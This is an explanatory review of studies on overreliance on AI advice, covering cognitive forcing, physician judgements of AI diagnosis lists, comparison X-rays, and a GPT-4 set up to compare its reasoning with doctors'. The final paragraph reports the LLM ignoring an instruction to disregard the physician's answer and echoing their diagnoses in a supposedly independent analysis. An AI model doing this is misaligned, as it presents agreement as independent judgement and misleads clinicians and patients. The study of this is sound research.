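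A transcript also doesn't record whether a user opened a link, searched the web or phoned a colleague, so a caseworker who did all three and then moved on would count as accepting the answer. The analysis excludes the last answer in a conversation because it has no reply, though the user may be leaving to check that answer or act on it. Users may also be wrong when they challenge an answer. The 28.7% therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that people verify or the share of errors that they catch.

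Much of the checking visible in transcripts consists of asking the LLM to back up its own answers. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again with follow-up prompts such as asking for sources or telling it that it was wrong. Participants kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

### Making people think first

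Designers can build checking into the task instead of leaving it to the user. Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can act on advice, for example by hiding the advice for half a minute or until they have entered their own answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that it can reduce overreliance. Biswas and Lin note that it also takes more effort.

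People who form their own answer first can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. But they may also stick to their first answer, as the German dermatologists did. In the re-arrest experiment, answering first didn't make people better at choosing when to follow the AI.

Another drawback of a compulsory delay is that it applies to good and bad advice alike. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 60 claims would take half an hour of a caseworker's day without showing them anything new.

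### Asking physicians to judge the AI

A more direct approach is to ask people whether the AI is right. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a quasi-experiment that tried this with 20 physicians in Japan. Each physician read 20 histories based on real patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to suggest up to three diagnoses of their own. Half of the AI's lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list for each case.

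The question didn't help physicians include the correct diagnosis. Those who had to answer it did so in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was designed to detect a gain of 15 percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The physicians' judgements suggest why. When the correct diagnosis was on the list, they said so 87% of the time, but when it was missing, they noticed only 36% of the time. They seem to have assumed that a list of ten plausible diagnoses probably contained the right one. Physicians who had judged the lists later typically estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group. This difference may also be due to chance, but there is no sign that the question made physicians more sceptical.

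Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had correctly judged whether the AI's list included the right diagnosis, and 20.8% when they had misjudged it. They treat good judgement of the AI as a contributor to good diagnosis, but the causation could just as well run the other way. A physician who recognises appendicitis can easily see whether it is on the list, but one who doesn't recognise it can't tell whether the list includes the right diagnosis, however carefully they check.

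### Comparison images

Physicians could judge an AI's diagnosis better if it came with new evidence. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) tested a design that retrieves four X-rays in which other physicians have confirmed the condition the AI suggests. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, the physician sees four X-rays of collapsed lungs and can compare them with the patient's before accepting the diagnosis.

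The 69 participants, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays from a list of 14 options. They had a different kind of help with each group of three X-rays. The AI was right about two thirds of the X-rays.

| Help | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
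| Diagnosis and comparison images | 69% | 27% |

When the AI was right, clinicians scored 5 points higher with comparison images than with the plain diagnosis, but each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. When the AI was wrong, the images made no difference. Solomon and colleagues infer that clinicians fall back on their own expertise in those cases. But the X-rays that the AI got wrong were also hard for people, so there were few correct answers that bad advice could have changed to wrong ones.

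All four images show the condition that the AI suggested, so they help a physician see how the patient's X-ray resembles it. To reject the suggestion, however, the physician may need to see a different condition that looks similar. In the skin-image experiment by Xu and colleagues, examples that shared the AI's diagnosis made lay people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Solomon and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence but not time, so we don't know how long physicians need to study four extra X-rays per patient.

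### An LLM that compares its reasoning with the doctor's

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its opinion with a physician's. After both had analysed the case, the LLM set out where they agreed and disagreed, listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and invited the physician to discuss the case.

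Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Forty-three gave their own answers before seeing the LLM's and could then revise them. The other 27 saw the LLM's analysis first. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
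| Physicians who answered before the LLM | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the LLM's analysis first | 85% |
| LLM alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with both ways of working than with ordinary references, and the 3-point difference between the two ways could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the LLM's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

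The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who later revised them. No one revised their answers without AI, so some of the 7-point gain may come from having a second try. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to the comparison of reasoning, because ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped physicians with the same cases in the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues. But no group in the new trial used ordinary GPT-4, and its participants had more experience with such tools. In the new trial, 8% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

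Among physicians who answered first, seeing the comparison raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%. The trial didn't separate correct from incorrect LLM advice, so it can't show whether the comparison helped physicians catch the LLM's errors.

Physicians took an average of 11.5 minutes per case when they answered first and 10.5 minutes when the LLM did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference grew to about a minute and a half and was statistically significant. The researchers didn't report a time for physicians working without the LLM, so it's unclear how much time the method adds in total.

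Asking the physician to answer first had another drawback, because the LLM was also given the physician's answer. The LLM was instructed to disregard it, but in a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the LLM had gone first. A second opinion that repeats the physician's diagnoses is least useful when they are wrong. A developer could avoid the problem by having the LLM finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer, and hiding that analysis until the physician has committed to an answer.
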